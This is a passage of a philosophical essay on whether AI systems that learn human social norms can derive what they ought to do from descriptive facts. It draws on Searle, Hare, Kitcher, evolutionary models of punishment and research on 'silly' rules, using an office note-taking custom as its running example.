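1. Jones said to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars."
2. Jones promised Smith the money.
3. Jones placed himself under an obligation to hand it over.
4. Jones is under that obligation.
5. Jones ought to pay Smith.

Searle admits that each step needs extra premises, but argues that none of them is moral. To get from line 1 to line 2, we add that anyone who says these words in the right conditions makes a promise, and that the conditions hold. Jones is awake, speaks English, is not joking and is not acting in a play. We can check all of this by observation. Line 3 follows because a promise is by definition an act of placing oneself under an obligation. Line 4 follows because someone who has placed himself under an obligation is under one, other things being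 equal. Line 5 follows because a person ought to do what he is under an obligation to do, again other things being equal.

The phrase "other things being equal" may contain a hidden moral premise. If Jones needs the five dollars to save a starving relative, other things are not equal, and it takes a moral judgement to see that. Searle replies that we need to make such a judgement only when someone offers a reason against paying. As a fallback, he moves the phrase into the conclusion, so that line 5 becomes "Other things being equal, Jones ought to pay." I think the fallback works, in the sense that the weaker conclusion would still be a real moral ought, and deriving even that from facts would be remarkable.

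R. M. Hare's more damaging objection, in *The Promising Game* (1964), concerns the earlier lines. He combines the two additions that take us from line 1 to line 3 into a single rule that anyone who says "I hereby promise" in the right conditions comes under an obligation. Searle regards this rule as a matter of how English speakers use words. Hare compares it with the baseball rule that a player who meets certain conditions is obliged to leave the field. With "in baseball" at the front, that statement is true by definition, because baseball is the game with those rules. Without "in baseball", it is a rule for playing, which people can accept or reject, rather than a definition.

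Hare also imagines a society that has the word "obligation" but no practice of promising. Its members think, for example, that parents are obliged to feed their children. Then someone proposes that people should be able to take on new obligations just by saying "I hereby undertake an obligation." The others don't see how saying the words could oblige anyone to do anything. To win them over, the proposer has to persuade them to adopt the principle that people must do what they have said they undertake to do. If they adopt it, they will have to do things they didn't have to do before, as well as having a new way of talking.

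Hare argues that the derivation uses "promise" in two senses. If promising just means saying certain words in certain conditions, line 2 follows from line 1, but whether promising obliges anyone remains open. If promising means taking on an obligation, line 3 follows from line 2, but whether Jones has promised remains open. Only someone who already accepts the institution of promising can derive line 3 from line 1.

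We could instead read the rule as a report that English speakers accept the institution. The premise is then descriptive, but the conclusion is only that English speakers think Jones ought to pay. Searle considers a similar objection, in which an anthropologist puts "according to them" in front of every step. He replies that the existence of this second argument doesn't show that the first is invalid. That's true, but if Hare is right, only the first argument needs a moral premise.

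This is hard to see with promising, because nearly all of us accept the institution, so Pigden offers a parallel from duelling. In 1829 the Earl of Winchilsea publicly accused the Duke of Wellington of plotting against Protestant liberties and refused to apologise. Wellington challenged him. Under the code of honour, a gentleman who had received a valid challenge was obliged to fight or apologise, other things being equal. If we replace "promise" with "challenge", Searle's five-line argument would show that Winchilsea ought to have fought or apologised. But many people at the time thought duelling barbaric and rejected the obligation, even though they understood what a challenge was.

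Someone can take the same attitude to promising. The philosopher William Godwin held in 1793 that we should do what is just whether or not we have promised it, and that a promise to do something unjust gives us no reason to do it. His view is eccentric, but he clearly knew what promises were.

Searle has an answer to the worry that any institution could impose obligations on anyone. He says that the very idea of an obligation involves accepting it in some way, so that Wellington could not have obliged Winchilsea just by issuing a challenge. Pigden thinks this is a convenient fiction, and gives the example of Orestes, whom Greek legend presents as obliged to avenge his father without ever having agreed to it. Pigden seems to me to be right about the concept. But suppose Searle is right. Then the office custom is in even more trouble, because Priya never agreed to take the notes. (One could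 say that she accepted the custom by taking the job, but she had no way of knowing about it when she applied.)

Searle's derivation shows only what someone ought to do according to a norm. The fact that Jones said the words in the right conditions implies that, according to the rules of promising, Jones ought to pay, other things being equal. Similarly, the facts about the office imply that, according to the office's norm, Priya ought to take the notes. To reach a moral conclusion about Jones, we have to add the premise that people morally ought to follow the rules of promising. That premise is very plausible, unlike the premise that people morally ought to follow the office's norm.

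### Reporting a rule and accepting it

Hare's picture may make moral principles look like a matter of taste, as though people choose whether to sign up to an institution. Foot objects to this in *Moral Arguments* (1958). If someone heard all the evidence about the shape of the earth and then asked why they should believe it was round, we would want to know how they answered that evidence. Foot thinks we should likewise expect someone who rejects the conclusion of a moral argument to say how they answer the argument. In *The Game Game* (1974), Mary Midgley objects to treating promising as a game, since we can hardly give it up when we lose interest.

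The two objections suggest that there are good reasons to accept the premise about promising, but they don't restore Searle's derivation. People who can't rely on each other's word can't plan much together, so they have a reason to keep promises that they never had to duel. We should therefore ask which norms are supported by reasons like this.

H. L. A. Hart's *The Concept of Law* (1961) describes an observer who watches traffic and notes that cars will probably stop when the light turns red. Hart calls this the external point of view. The drivers take the internal point of view. They treat the red light as a reason to stop and think it justifies them in criticising anyone who doesn't. An observer who recorded only the stopping and the angry hooting would miss this. A better observer would report that the drivers accept a rule, and could do so without accepting the rule personally.

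The forecasting tool that gave Priya a probability of 0.8 was like the observer who predicts the traffic. A more sophisticated tool might report that the staff regard the custom as a standard and think women who decline deserve the cool look. That report would describe the office better, but it would still be only a description, because the staff's acceptance of the rule is a fact about them.

*Explaining Norms* (2013), by Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood, includes acceptance in its definition of a norm. It says that a norm exists in a group when a significant proportion of its members have the relevant normative attitudes, such as judging that people must do something, and a significant proportion know this. Leibo and colleagues instead define a norm by its pattern of sanctions. If the staff give cool looks to women who decline to take the notes, but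 do so purely out of habit and none of them thinks that declining is wrong, the office has a norm according to Leibo and colleagues but not according to Brennan and colleagues. Including normative judgements in the definition, as Brennan and colleagues do, doesn't get us closer to an ought, because "Most of the staff judge that a woman ought to take the notes" can be true when their judgement is mistaken.

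People can even use the word "ought" without accepting the rule behind it. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gives the example of someone at a dinner party who sees nothing wrong with eating meat, and does so, but tells a vegetarian friend, "You shouldn't eat this dish. It contains meat." Raz calls this a detached statement. It gives advice from a point of view that the speaker need not share, so it doesn't express the speaker's own view, but it isn't a prediction or a sociological claim either.

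Much of what people ask chatbots for is detached advice, such as what to wear to a funeral in another country or how to address a bishop. A system trained on records of what people approve of might give such advice very well, and a good theory of appropriateness should help us build one. The advice is useful because the person asking has already decided to respect the relevant norms, just as Raz's friend has already decided not to eat meat. But nobody in the meeting has asked the assistant what the custom requires, and its answer determines who does the work. If a colleague tells Priya, "By the custom here, it's your turn," she can say what she thinks of the custom, whereas the assistant applies the custom to her when it puts her name in the calendar.

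A defender of the custom could appeal to Foot's 1972 paper on etiquette. Foot argues that rules of etiquette apply to people regardless of what they want, but that this alone gives nobody a reason to follow them, and that the same is true of moral judgements. The defender could then say that if morality has no more automatic authority than etiquette, the assistant might as well follow etiquette.

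But the comparison weakens the case that morality has automatic authority without strengthening the case that etiquette does. On Foot's view at the time, people have reason to act morally because of things they care about, such as other people's welfare. A company that cares about treating its staff fairly therefore has a reason to override the custom, and the custom's existence gives it no comparable reason to comply. Foot later revised her position on whether moral judgements necessarily supply reasons for action, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018).

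### When does a norm give someone a reason?

Existing norms affect what we ought to do. It would be absurd to drive on the left in France on the grounds that "everyone here drives on the right" is only a descriptive claim. There are at least three good explanations of how such facts come to matter.

The simplest case is coordination. If everyone else drives on the right, a self-driving car that keeps left will endanger people. So it ought to keep right, given that it ought not to endanger people. That moral premise is so obvious that we don't notice we are using it, but without it, the fact about other drivers doesn't imply that the car ought to keep right. A driver who wanted to cause a crash could use the same fact to decide to keep left. The premise also explains why what the car ought to do changes when the norm does. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right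 in September 1967, the same concern for safety that had required drivers to keep left now required them to keep right.

Kim and colleagues give a subtler example. Pushing out of a side street into moving traffic without waiting for a gap is wrong in some places but can be acceptable in others, because drivers on the main road there expect it and make room. They say that what people accept is a fact relevant to applying an ethical principle, but doesn't replace the principle.

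The note-taking custom is somewhat like driving on the right. Somebody has to take the notes, two people taking them would be a waste, and a custom saves everyone from discussing it each time. But a rota would do this equally well. More importantly, the custom may have been of some use before the company bought the assistant, but the assistant removes most of the need for it. Drivers rely on a convention because they can't consult one another at every bend. The people in a meeting can all see the name the assistant has put in the calendar, so any name it chooses will coordinate them.

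A social fact can also become a reason through legitimate expectations. Take the employee who leaves early on Fridays to collect a child from school. If the manager has told the employee to count on this, the assistant has a good reason not to book the employee for a meeting at that time. The moral principle is something like the one T. M. Scanlon defends in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Very roughly, if you deliberately lead someone to expect that you will do something, knowing they want to be assured of it, you must do it unless they release you or you have some special justification.

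Priya's colleagues expect her to take the notes in the sense that they predict she will, and perhaps also in the sense that they think they are entitled to it. But she has never led them to count on it in the way that the manager led the employee to count on Fridays. If long habit were enough to create an entitlement, anyone who put up with something for two years would be obliged to put up with it for a third. The colleagues' predictions might still be a reason to announce the change in advance, though hardly a reason not to make it. If Tom has booked a call for straight after the meeting because he has never had to write up notes, it would be considerate to warn him before giving him the job.

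The principle of fair play may also explain why we should follow a practice's rules. According to *Promises, Practices, and Reciprocity* (2014), this is the dominant view among philosophers who ground promising in a social practice, and it comes from John Rawls. Under this principle, people who benefit from a cooperative scheme should do their share to keep it going. Someone who relies on other people's promises and breaks their own is taking advantage of everyone else. For Rawls, the duty applies only if the scheme is just and the person has willingly accepted its benefits.

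The principle is controversial. Robert Nozick imagined a neighbourhood that sets up a public address system. Each resident runs it for a day, playing records and telling stories. Suppose you have sometimes enjoyed listening from your window. Nozick doubts that you must therefore give up a day when your turn comes, and many people agree. The case shows at least that receiving a benefit isn't always enough to create an obligation.

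But let's grant the principle of fair play, since it sounds the most favourable to established practices. In the office, everyone uses the notes, but only the women write them. A scheme that assigns work by sex probably isn't just, so fair play gives Priya no duty to continue it. If the principle implies anything here, it is about Tom, who has used other people's notes for two years without writing any.

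(Sanctions can give people reasons too, though of a cruder kind. Priya has some reason to accept the job when a colleague asks her, because refusing will earn her a cool look. The assistant has no such reason to choose her, and by choosing her it puts her in the position where she must either do the work or take the look.)

We can't say in general whether an AI has reason to follow existing norms. When a self-driving car keeps right, it follows a norm that protects everyone on the road, that other drivers reasonably rely on, and that applies equally to all of them. Without those features, it would still be a norm, because the definition requires only that people do something and disapprove of those who don't. But those facts alone don't show that anyone ought to comply.

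### The formal charge against imitating people

Kim and colleagues apply the is-ought gap directly to AI, and they express it in symbols. Let $p$ be the full set of premises behind a conclusion $c$. Let $N_p$ mean that at least one of the premises is normative, $N_c$ that the conclusion is normative, and $G_c$ that the premises alone ground the conclusion. Their principle, which they adapt from the philosophers Jack Woods and Barry Maguire, is that for every such argument

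$$(N_c \land G_c) \rightarrow N_p$$

In words, if a conclusion is normative and its premises fully ground it, then at least one of the premises is normative. Turning this around gives

$$\lnot N_p \rightarrow (\lnot N_c \lor \lnot G_c)$$

If none of an argument's premises is normative, either its conclusion isn't normative or the premises don't ground it. A record of what people do therefore can't by itself justify a claim about what a system that learns from human behaviour ought to do.

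They use the word "ground" to deal with Prior's argument. In a footnote, they accept that "Not all people are truth-tellers or deception is ethical" follows validly from "Few people tell the truth", but reply that the premise gives no support to the part about deception. Pigden shows much the same thing more precisely by replacing the moral part of such a conclusion with a claim about hedgehogs, which leaves the inference valid.

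Stating the principle in symbols doesn't prove it. Kim and colleagues support it by saying that the conclusion of a valid argument never contains information that wasn't in the premises, but Prior's examples are a problem for that claim. The work of Pigden, Schurz and Russell supports the principle much better. The word "ground" is also ambiguous. Philosophers often say that one fact grounds another when the second holds because of the first, and many of them think that an act can be wrong just because it hurts someone. If that is right, a descriptive fact can ground a normative one in this sense, and the principle is false. The principle is more defensible if "ground" means "justify by argument". On that reading, a developer who wants to show that an AI ought to imitate people will need to defend a normative premise.

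Kim and colleagues consider adding a normative premise, such as "machines ought to have our values". They concede that this would make the argument valid, so the is-ought gap would no longer be an objection to it.

Their remaining complaints, about cheating and about values that people observe in others but don't want for themselves, concern whether the premise is true. Anyone who rejects the premise because machines that copied cheats would do harm must assume that harm is bad, which is also a moral premise. I don't see this as a weakness. Once both sides have stated their premises, they are having an ordinary moral argument, in which it's fair to point out that a principle has terrible consequences.

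Kim and colleagues object in the same way to the idea that a machine can learn what is right from a vote. Someone can make a valid argument from a poll by adding the premise that the option with the most points is the right thing to do. They point out that Pennsylvania's constitutional convention of 1837–38 voted 77 to 45 to deny Black men the right to vote. Anyone who thinks the delegates were wrong has to reject or at least restrict that premise.

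"Machines ought to have our values" needs restricting for similar reasons. It implies that a self-driving car in France should keep right, which is correct. But if "our values" are whatever a community's conduct and disapproval reveal, it also implies that the meeting assistant should pick Priya.

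## Does the function of norms supply a standard for judging them?

We might find a way to restrict "machines ought to have our values" by asking what norms are for. The is-ought gap doesn't trouble us when we judge a knife, because once we know that it is for cutting, we can judge it by how well it cuts. If norms are for solving the problems of living together, then perhaps a good norm is one that solves them well, and an AI ought to follow the good ones.

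Leibo and colleagues give some support to the idea that norms can be judged by their function. They call a group's shared sense of what is appropriate a "culturally evolved conflict resolution technology" that serves collective flourishing. But they also mention, in parentheses, that it can stabilise bad behaviour. Anyone who judges norms by their function has to explain why stabilising bad behaviour counts as a malfunction.

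### What gives a thing a function

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function. Ruth Millikan, whose account of convention the appropriateness papers use, explained the difference in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). Very roughly, a thing's function is whatever earlier things of its kind did that explains why the kind still exists. Hearts that pumped kept animals alive long enough to have offspring with hearts, and the noise contributed nothing. Because function depends on ancestry, a diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, which is why we can call it defective. *From Is to Ought*, which tries to build an objective kind of normativity out of biology, describes a proper function as something an adaptation "is supposed or ought to do yet may fail to do".

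So facts about a norm's history do give us a standard for judging it. But this "ought" is much like the "ought" according to the norm. The hooks on a tapeworm's head are supposed to grip the intestine, and a vet can report that they work well without recommending that anyone leave the worm there. Similarly, a code of silence among gangsters may persist because earlier silence kept gangsters out of prison. The code is then good by the standard of its function if it protects gangsters from the police, but that doesn't show that anyone should follow it.

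Together, Millikan's two accounts also make it hard to defend a particular convention by its function, since precedent can keep a convention going even if an alternative would work just as well. The practice of asking women to take the notes may have no function beyond quickly settling who takes them. Or it may persist because it saves men work, in which case that is its function, and the practice performs it very well.

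### Kitcher's ethical project

The philosopher Philip Kitcher has a more promising version of the argument. In *The Ethical Project* (2011), he argues that ethics as a whole has a function, so particular norms can be criticised for failing to serve it.

*Précis of The Ethical Project* (Kitcher, 2012) begins with the social life our ancestors probably shared with chimpanzees and bonobos. Animals can live in groups of mixed age and sex only if they have some psychological altruism, meaning that they adjust their wishes to what they perceive others to want, and not just to get something back. But this altruism is limited. An animal that responds to an ally's wishes in the morning may ignore them in the afternoon when there is food to grab. These lapses, which Kitcher calls altruism failures, cause fights, and the group then spends hours grooming to restore the peace.

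Humans found a better remedy for altruism failures once they could give themselves and one another commands. Kitcher imagines small bands discussing their troubles and agreeing on rules. The earliest rules were probably to share scarce food and not to start fights. On this account, ethics is a social technology whose original function is to remedy altruism failures.

Like other technologies, ethics acquires new functions as it develops. Cars and aeroplanes helped people to travel further, but they also created a need for traffic signals and safety inspections. In the same way, rules about sharing encouraged people to divide the work, which led to specialised roles and to ambitions beyond having enough to eat. Kitcher counts the widening of human possibilities as a later function of ethics. Ethical progress consists in fulfilling these functions better. Morality can therefore improve without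 a perfect version to approach, just as transport can improve without a perfect vehicle.

Kitcher then defines truth in terms of progress. "Lying is wrong" is true if people adopt the rule against lying in a progressive change and would keep it through an indefinite series of further progressive changes. According to the London Review of Books review of *The Ethical Project*, ethical beliefs are true on this view if they survive human evolutionary and cultural development. That summary is slightly too simple because the changes must be progressive, so a rule doesn't become true just by lasting when its victims are too weak to overturn it.

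Kitcher's main example of progress is John Woolman, an eighteenth-century Quaker whose employer asked him to write the contract for the sale of an enslaved woman. Woolman wrote it, felt uneasy, and spent much of the rest of his life arguing against slavery. In Kitcher's view, Woolman started a conversation that eventually led people to see the disregard of enslaved people's wishes as an altruism failure. Kitcher doesn't think Woolman detected a moral fact that his neighbours had missed.

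Kitcher's standard also gives an attractive result in the office case. If Priya would rather not take the notes every week and her colleagues ignore this, that is an altruism failure, and an assistant that keeps picking her makes it worse. So we seem to have moved from the natural history of ethics to a criticism of a local norm.

### Treating the cause or the symptoms

Buchanan (2012) argues in *The Open-ended Normativity of the Ethical* that Kitcher conflates two functions. One is to reduce the social harm that altruism failures cause, such as fighting. The other is to remedy the failures themselves, whether or not that is the best way to reduce the harm. A repressive elite could achieve the first without the second by threatening severe penalties against anyone who makes trouble. Fights would become rare, but most people's wishes would still be ignored.

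Kitcher says such a regime treats the symptoms and leaves the disease alone. Buchanan asks why that should count against it, if people first adopted rules to relieve the symptoms. In Kitcher's story, early bands needed every adult's cooperation, so each adult could in effect veto a rule, and a band could keep the peace only by attending to everyone's wishes. But Kitcher accepts that this equality ended thousands of years ago. Buchanan thinks a commitment to attend to everyone's wishes, even when a ruler could keep order without doing so, looks very much like a moral commitment.

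Kitcher (2012), in *Afterthoughts. Reply to Comments*, replies that an altruism failure is just a failure to respond to what others want, which an observer can detect. He says the concept isn't a moral one and doesn't mean falling short of equal concern for everyone. He compares limited altruism to a parasitic infection, whose effects are so widespread that one has to deal with the underlying cause.

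This answers part of the objection. We can observe whether Priya's colleagues ignore her wishes, but we can also observe how often people in the office quarrel, and we still need to know which of these to care about. The custom does well if we judge it by how little people quarrel, since the women rarely complain and Tom never does, but badly if we judge it by whether people respond to each other's wishes. If early rules spread because bands that fought less did better, Millikan's test seems to favour judging the custom by how little people quarrel. Most of us would prefer to judge it by whether people respond to each other's wishes, and that preference doesn't come from a view about how early rules spread.

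On Kitcher's account, functions arise from problems. In the *Afterthoughts* he considers the charge that this is "crypto-normative", because calling something a problem already evaluates it. He answers that the conditions of early social life would frustrate almost any human being, whatever that person wanted, and that we can establish this the same way we establish that humans normally have 23 pairs of chromosomes. That seems right, but it doesn't imply that we ought to relieve the frustration without a further premise, even if hardly anybody would reject that premise.

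Kitcher's history is also open to some doubt. Braddock and Rosenberg (2012) suggest that ethics arose to solve other problems, which our ancestors had to solve long before the date Kitcher gives. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists several more possibilities, including that norms began as a way to eat together without disgusting one another, or to avoid poisons and parasites. Kitcher admits that parts of his history show only how things might have happened. Even if archaeologists found conclusive evidence for the parasite theory, it would be very strange to conclude that Woolman had been wrong about slavery, or that the assistant should go back to picking Priya.

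The same reviewer asks a version of Moore's question: whether it is good to fulfil the functions of ethics. Kitcher replies to Hume that nobody starts from bare facts. People already have ethical commitments as well as factual beliefs, and we need to know how groups should revise both when they learn something new. This is a sensible description of moral thinking, but it uses those commitments as premises.

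Kitcher needs such commitments most when functions conflict. Remedying altruism failures favours attending equally to everybody, while widening human possibilities may favour giving extra resources to the very talented. He doesn't claim that we can learn from history how to weigh these. He proposes an ideal of equal opportunity for a worthwhile life, to be tested in a conversation that represents everyone, and says repeatedly that a philosopher can only make proposals. He also argues that people who want to ignore large classes of altruism failures would struggle to say how ethical discussion should go on without the people they ignore. Perhaps they would, but a comfortable elite might be happy to hold a discussion that excludes those people.

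### Why a harmful norm can last

A more modest argument from function, which doesn't depend on how ethics began, is that a custom that has lasted must be doing something useful, so an AI should defer to it. The best-known reason to doubt this is that punishment can make a custom last whether or not it is useful, as Boyd and Richerson (1992) argue in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*.

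Boyd and Richerson were working on a puzzle about punishment. Groups can get people to cooperate by punishing those who don't, but punishing takes effort and may provoke retaliation. As Henrich and Boyd (2001) put it, punishers provide a public good, so people who cooperate but leave the punishing to others can exploit them. We would then expect punishment to die out, and cooperation with it. Boyd and Richerson showed that both can last if people follow what they called a moralistic strategy, which is to comply with the norm, punish those who don't comply, and also punish those who fail to punish.

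A simplified version shows what happens to the benefit to the group. Suppose a group has $n$ members, and that universal compliance is worth $B$ to each of them, before subtracting the cost $c$ of complying. Each person's compliance contributes an equal share of the benefit, $B/n$. A member who defies the norm can expect punishment costing $p$. When everyone else complies, a member gets $B - c$ by complying and $B - B/n - p$ by defying. So complying is better when

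$$p > c - \frac{B}{n}$$

The full benefit $B$ appears in both payoffs and cancels out, leaving only one person's share, which is close to zero in a large group. The norm is then stable as long as being punished is worse than complying.

Suppose that complying lowers a member's payoff by 2 and that defying lowers it by 5 through expected punishment. Ignoring the tiny share $B/n$, the member's payoffs are as follows.

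| | Norm gives each member 10 | Norm costs each member 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | 10 − 2 = 8 | −10 − 2 = −12 |
| Defy alone | 10 − 5 = 5 | −10 − 5 = −15 |

Complying is better by 3 in both columns. In a group of 100, including the share changes this to 3.1 for the useful norm and 2.9 for the harmful one. If the members of the second group all dropped the norm together, each would go from −12 to 0, but no one can gain by defying it alone.

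The decision to punish works in the same way. People will punish if they lose less by punishing than by being penalized for not punishing, and the group's benefit again doesn't affect the decision. A single rule can treat anyone who lets an offender off as another offender, which avoids the need for an endless series of rules about punishing non-punishers. Henrich and Boyd solve this problem differently. When nearly everyone complies, people rarely have to punish at the higher levels, so they lose very little by being willing to, and a weak tendency to copy the majority is enough to keep them willing. That tendency would preserve a harmful norm just as well as a useful one.

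The result shows that a harmful norm can survive once it is established, not that such norms are likely to become established. It also concerns people who defy the norm one at a time, and a large enough group of dissenters might make punishment ineffective. And in many real cases, people don't seem to punish those who fail to punish. In the office, that would mean giving a cool look to anyone who didn't give Priya one. But a cool look takes little effort, so it wouldn't take much to keep people giving them.

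Kitcher himself cites this theorem in the *Afterthoughts* as assurance that evolution permits the path he traces from early social life to rule-governed societies. The theorem is enough for that purpose, since he only needs to show that punishment could have sustained the early rules. But punishment could have sustained almost any other rules too, so a rule's survival is poor evidence that it remedies altruism failures. Kitcher doesn't claim otherwise, and he calls the record of ethical progress "spotty". A developer who built an AI to defer to whatever rules have lasted, however, would need to claim that survival is good evidence.

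### Rules that help without having a point

Even a rule with pointless content can be useful. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call a rule "silly" if following it brings no direct material payoff to anyone else, and "important" if it does. The people who follow a silly rule need not think it silly. Among the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil, men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows, and keep them warm in smoke. On nine foraging trips in one season, ethnographers counted 402 arrows carried and 9 used, and the hunters killed most of the game with a shotgun. The one man who made his arrows too long and used bright feathers was mocked.

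Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that silly rules show people whether bystanders will help to enforce the important ones. Someone deciding whether to stay in a group needs to know this, and can find out at little risk by watching how bystanders react when someone uses the wrong feathers.

The simulations used groups of 100 agents, some of them punishers and the rest not. In each interaction, one agent was a potential victim and another was a bystander. If the bystander was a punisher, the rule held. Under an important rule, the victim then gained 1, and otherwise lost 1. Under a silly rule, the victim gained and lost nothing. Punishers paid a small cost to signal their type, and any agent could leave the group for good and receive 0 from then on. Adding silly rules created extra interactions without making important ones less frequent. The researchers ran 1,000 groups under each of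 several conditions:

- When 60% of agents were punishers and everyone was already fairly sure of this, silly rules did harm. Groups with more of them lost more members and collapsed more often, because the agents paid for information they didn't need.
- When 60% were punishers but agents had become very unsure of it, cheap silly rules helped. With silly rules governing 90% of interactions, about three quarters of groups survived for 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members left. Groups with fewer silly rules lost more of their members before they stabilised.
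- When only 40% were punishers, staying in the group was a bad bet. Groups with many cheap silly rules collapsed faster, which was better for the agents, since they found out sooner that they should leave.

Köster, Hadfield-Menell, Leibo and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, found a different benefit. Their agents learned by trial and error, moving around a simulated world and eating berries worth 4 points each. Pink berries were poisonous. A hundred time steps after an agent ate one, the berries it ate were worth only 1 point each, and the delay made it hard for the agent to learn that the pink berry was the cause.

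Agents could also zap each other with a beam. The zapper lost 20 points and the target lost 35. In one condition there were no taboos. In another, eating a pink berry made an agent appear a different colour to the others, and any agent that zapped it while it looked that way gained 15 points instead of losing 20. A third condition added a taboo on a harmless berry, with the same consequences.

The agents learned to avoid the poison only when there was a taboo. For part of the training, the groups with an extra, pointless taboo earned the most. Their advantage over the groups with only the useful taboo was statistically significant in the fourth, fifth and sixth of ten training periods, though the sixth was no longer significant after correcting for ten comparisons. This is probably because the second taboo gave agents more practice at punishing. Chasing an offender is the same skill whatever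 the offence, and once agents punished reliably, others learned faster to leave the pink berries alone. Across the 15 populations with only the useful taboo, more punishment early on was associated with much less poisoning later (a correlation of −0.79). The correlation was weaker with both taboos (−0.39) and not statistically significant.

These studies support the idea that norms can have a function that no participant knows about, and they are a good reason not to abolish every custom that looks pointless. But a taboo on another harmless berry would have given the agents the same practice, so the benefit doesn't come from the content of the silly rule. The experimenters also chose the taboos and rewarded agents for enforcing them. If they had put the taboo on the most nourishing berry, the same incentives would presumably have taught the agents to avoid it.

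The note-taking custom might give the office some practice in enforcing norms, but so might a custom of bringing biscuits on one's birthday, which doesn't give women extra work. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define a rule as important, rather than silly, as long as somebody benefits when people comply with it. The note-taking custom is important by this definition because Tom gets an hour of his week back when Priya complies.

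Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that an AI system should learn to tell important rules from silly ones, so that it can give priority to the important ones when following them all would be very burdensome. That seems right, but the system can't tell them apart just by watching enforcement, because people may punish violations of both equally harshly. It has to look at who gains and who loses from each rule, and someone has to decide whose gains and losses count.

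Researchers now also use silly norms to test language models. *Reading the Room* (2026) describes a set of 48, built partly from arbitrary instructions such as writing more than 400 words. A model has to infer the norms from how a simulated community reacts. The researchers chose arbitrary norms so that a model couldn't succeed by using what it already knew. A high score would show that a model can pick up a community's norms, but by design, the test doesn't measure whether those norms are worth following.

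### Do better norms win out?

Boyd and Richerson's model describes a single group, but a defender of long-lasting norms can reply that groups also compete. Richerson and colleagues (2003) apply the idea of group selection to culture. People learn from those around them, so groups come to differ in their norms and pass the differences on. In the worked example, both norms are stable, but members of one group end up with 8 each and members of the other with −12. The first group may grow faster, win more wars, attract migrants or find imitators. If so, useful norms will tend to spread at the expense of harmful ones.

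This probably restores some connection between survival and merit, but a loose one, partly because the process can be slow. Soltis, Boyd and Richerson estimated in 1995, from records of how often groups in New Guinea died out, that a single trait would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way. Copying successful neighbours can be much faster, but only if people can tell which customs made those neighbours successful.

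Selection also needs groups with different norms. If nearly every office expects women to take the notes, an office is unlikely to lose staff or customers to a fairer competitor, and the custom can last indefinitely without being tested. This is a particular problem for the theory of appropriateness, because it defines norms as widely shared, and the more widely people share a norm, the fewer competing groups lack it.

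Group selection favours the success of the group, which can be bad for outsiders and for many members. Norms that support cattle raiding, like those of the Turkana, could spread because raiders take other people's cattle. A norm that pressured women to have more children than they wanted could spread because it made the group grow. An AI that followed the norms that had done best under group selection might therefore be following those of the most effective raiders.

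Cooperation within groups may not even have needed group selection. In *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015) ran simulations in which punishers could let some offences go and free-riders could start contributing after being punished. Under these and other more realistic assumptions, punishing could leave the individuals who did it better off. If punishment evolved this way, a society's enforcement of cooperative norms doesn't show that competition between groups has been weeding out its bad norms.

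### What evolution favoured and what we want

Dearnaley's forum post *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* proposes using the evolutionary explanation of human moral intuitions to help define "human values" for AI alignment. This would replace Eliezer Yudkowsky's older proposal, which Dearnaley considers too vague, that AI should pursue what humanity would want if we knew more and thought faster.

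The post carefully distinguishes three uses of "ought". By default, "one should do this" means that humans, for evolutionary reasons, tend to judge as if one should. In the evolutionary sense, an organism should do whatever tends to increase its inclusive fitness, roughly its success in passing on its genes, including through relatives. In the engineering sense, a designer should do whatever will make the customers happier. Dearnaley says that the field studying moral intuitions avoids Hume's problem entirely, because its questions are all factual.

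That is true of the field, but the post also contains advice, and there the senses of "should" begin to diverge. Dearnaley argues that an AI is a tool, like a beaver's dam, and that we should build it to care about human well-being and should not give it moral weight of its own. But Dearnaley also concedes that people find it natural to treat AI systems as if they mattered morally, so what humans tend to judge may differ from what promotes fitness. Dearnaley sides with fitness and calls the advice prudential rather than moral, on the grounds that giving AI rights could lead to human extinction.

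Prudential advice still needs a premise about what the reader has reason to want. The premise about extinction is easy to accept because almost everyone wants humanity to survive, not because extinction is bad for our genes. Dearnaley compares the mistake to eating too much sugar and dying of diabetes, which is "maladaptive — and thus also clearly a bad idea". The "thus" is doubtful, because a childless eighty-year-old with no living relatives has no fitness left to lose but still has an excellent reason not to die of diabetes. Similarly, a couple who use contraception because they don't want children may be lowering their fitness, but that alone gives them no reason to stop.

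A knife's function seems to supply a standard for judging it only because we usually want knives for cutting. Someone who wants to spread butter does better with a blunt one, and learning that people first made knives to cut meat gives them no reason to want a sharp one. We can judge an office's way of assigning notes by whether it produces good notes, takes little time and divides the work fairly, but we chose those tests because we care about the results. If a historian discovered that the custom had survived for a century because it freed men to talk, that would explain why Priya keeps getting the job, but the assistant would still need a reason to give it to her.

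## Does pragmatism remove the need for a further justification?

Joel Leibo and colleagues answer the demand for a further justification with the pragmatism of the American philosopher Richard Rorty (1931–2007). Their 2025 paper on society as a patchwork quilt takes its title from Rorty, who said that moral progress is more like sewing a very large quilt than "getting a clearer vision of something true and deep". On this view, people have managed to live together even though nobody has found a foundation for morality outside human practices. A good theory of how they manage it might then be all that an AI developer needs.

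### Judging by usefulness

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues give the fullest statement of this pragmatism in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025). They say a pragmatist asks whether a proposition is useful for some purpose, not whether it is true. Their example is physics, where the classical vocabulary refers to particles and the quantum vocabulary to waves. A pragmatist calls both useful and leaves physicists to use them. They also borrow William James's test of asking whether a distinction makes any practical difference and dropping it if it doesn't. So they set aside whether an AI is really a person and ask which rights and responsibilities it would be useful to give it.

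Leibo and colleagues treat facts in a similar way. In the quilt paper, they ask whether their view means denying the distinction between fact and opinion, and answer "In important ways, yes." In their view, what a community calls a fact depends on its standards of evidence, which are norms and vary as other norms do. Some communities trust repeatable experiments, while others trust sacred texts or their elders. They later soften this by separating disagreements that better information might resolve from those that come from incompatible values.

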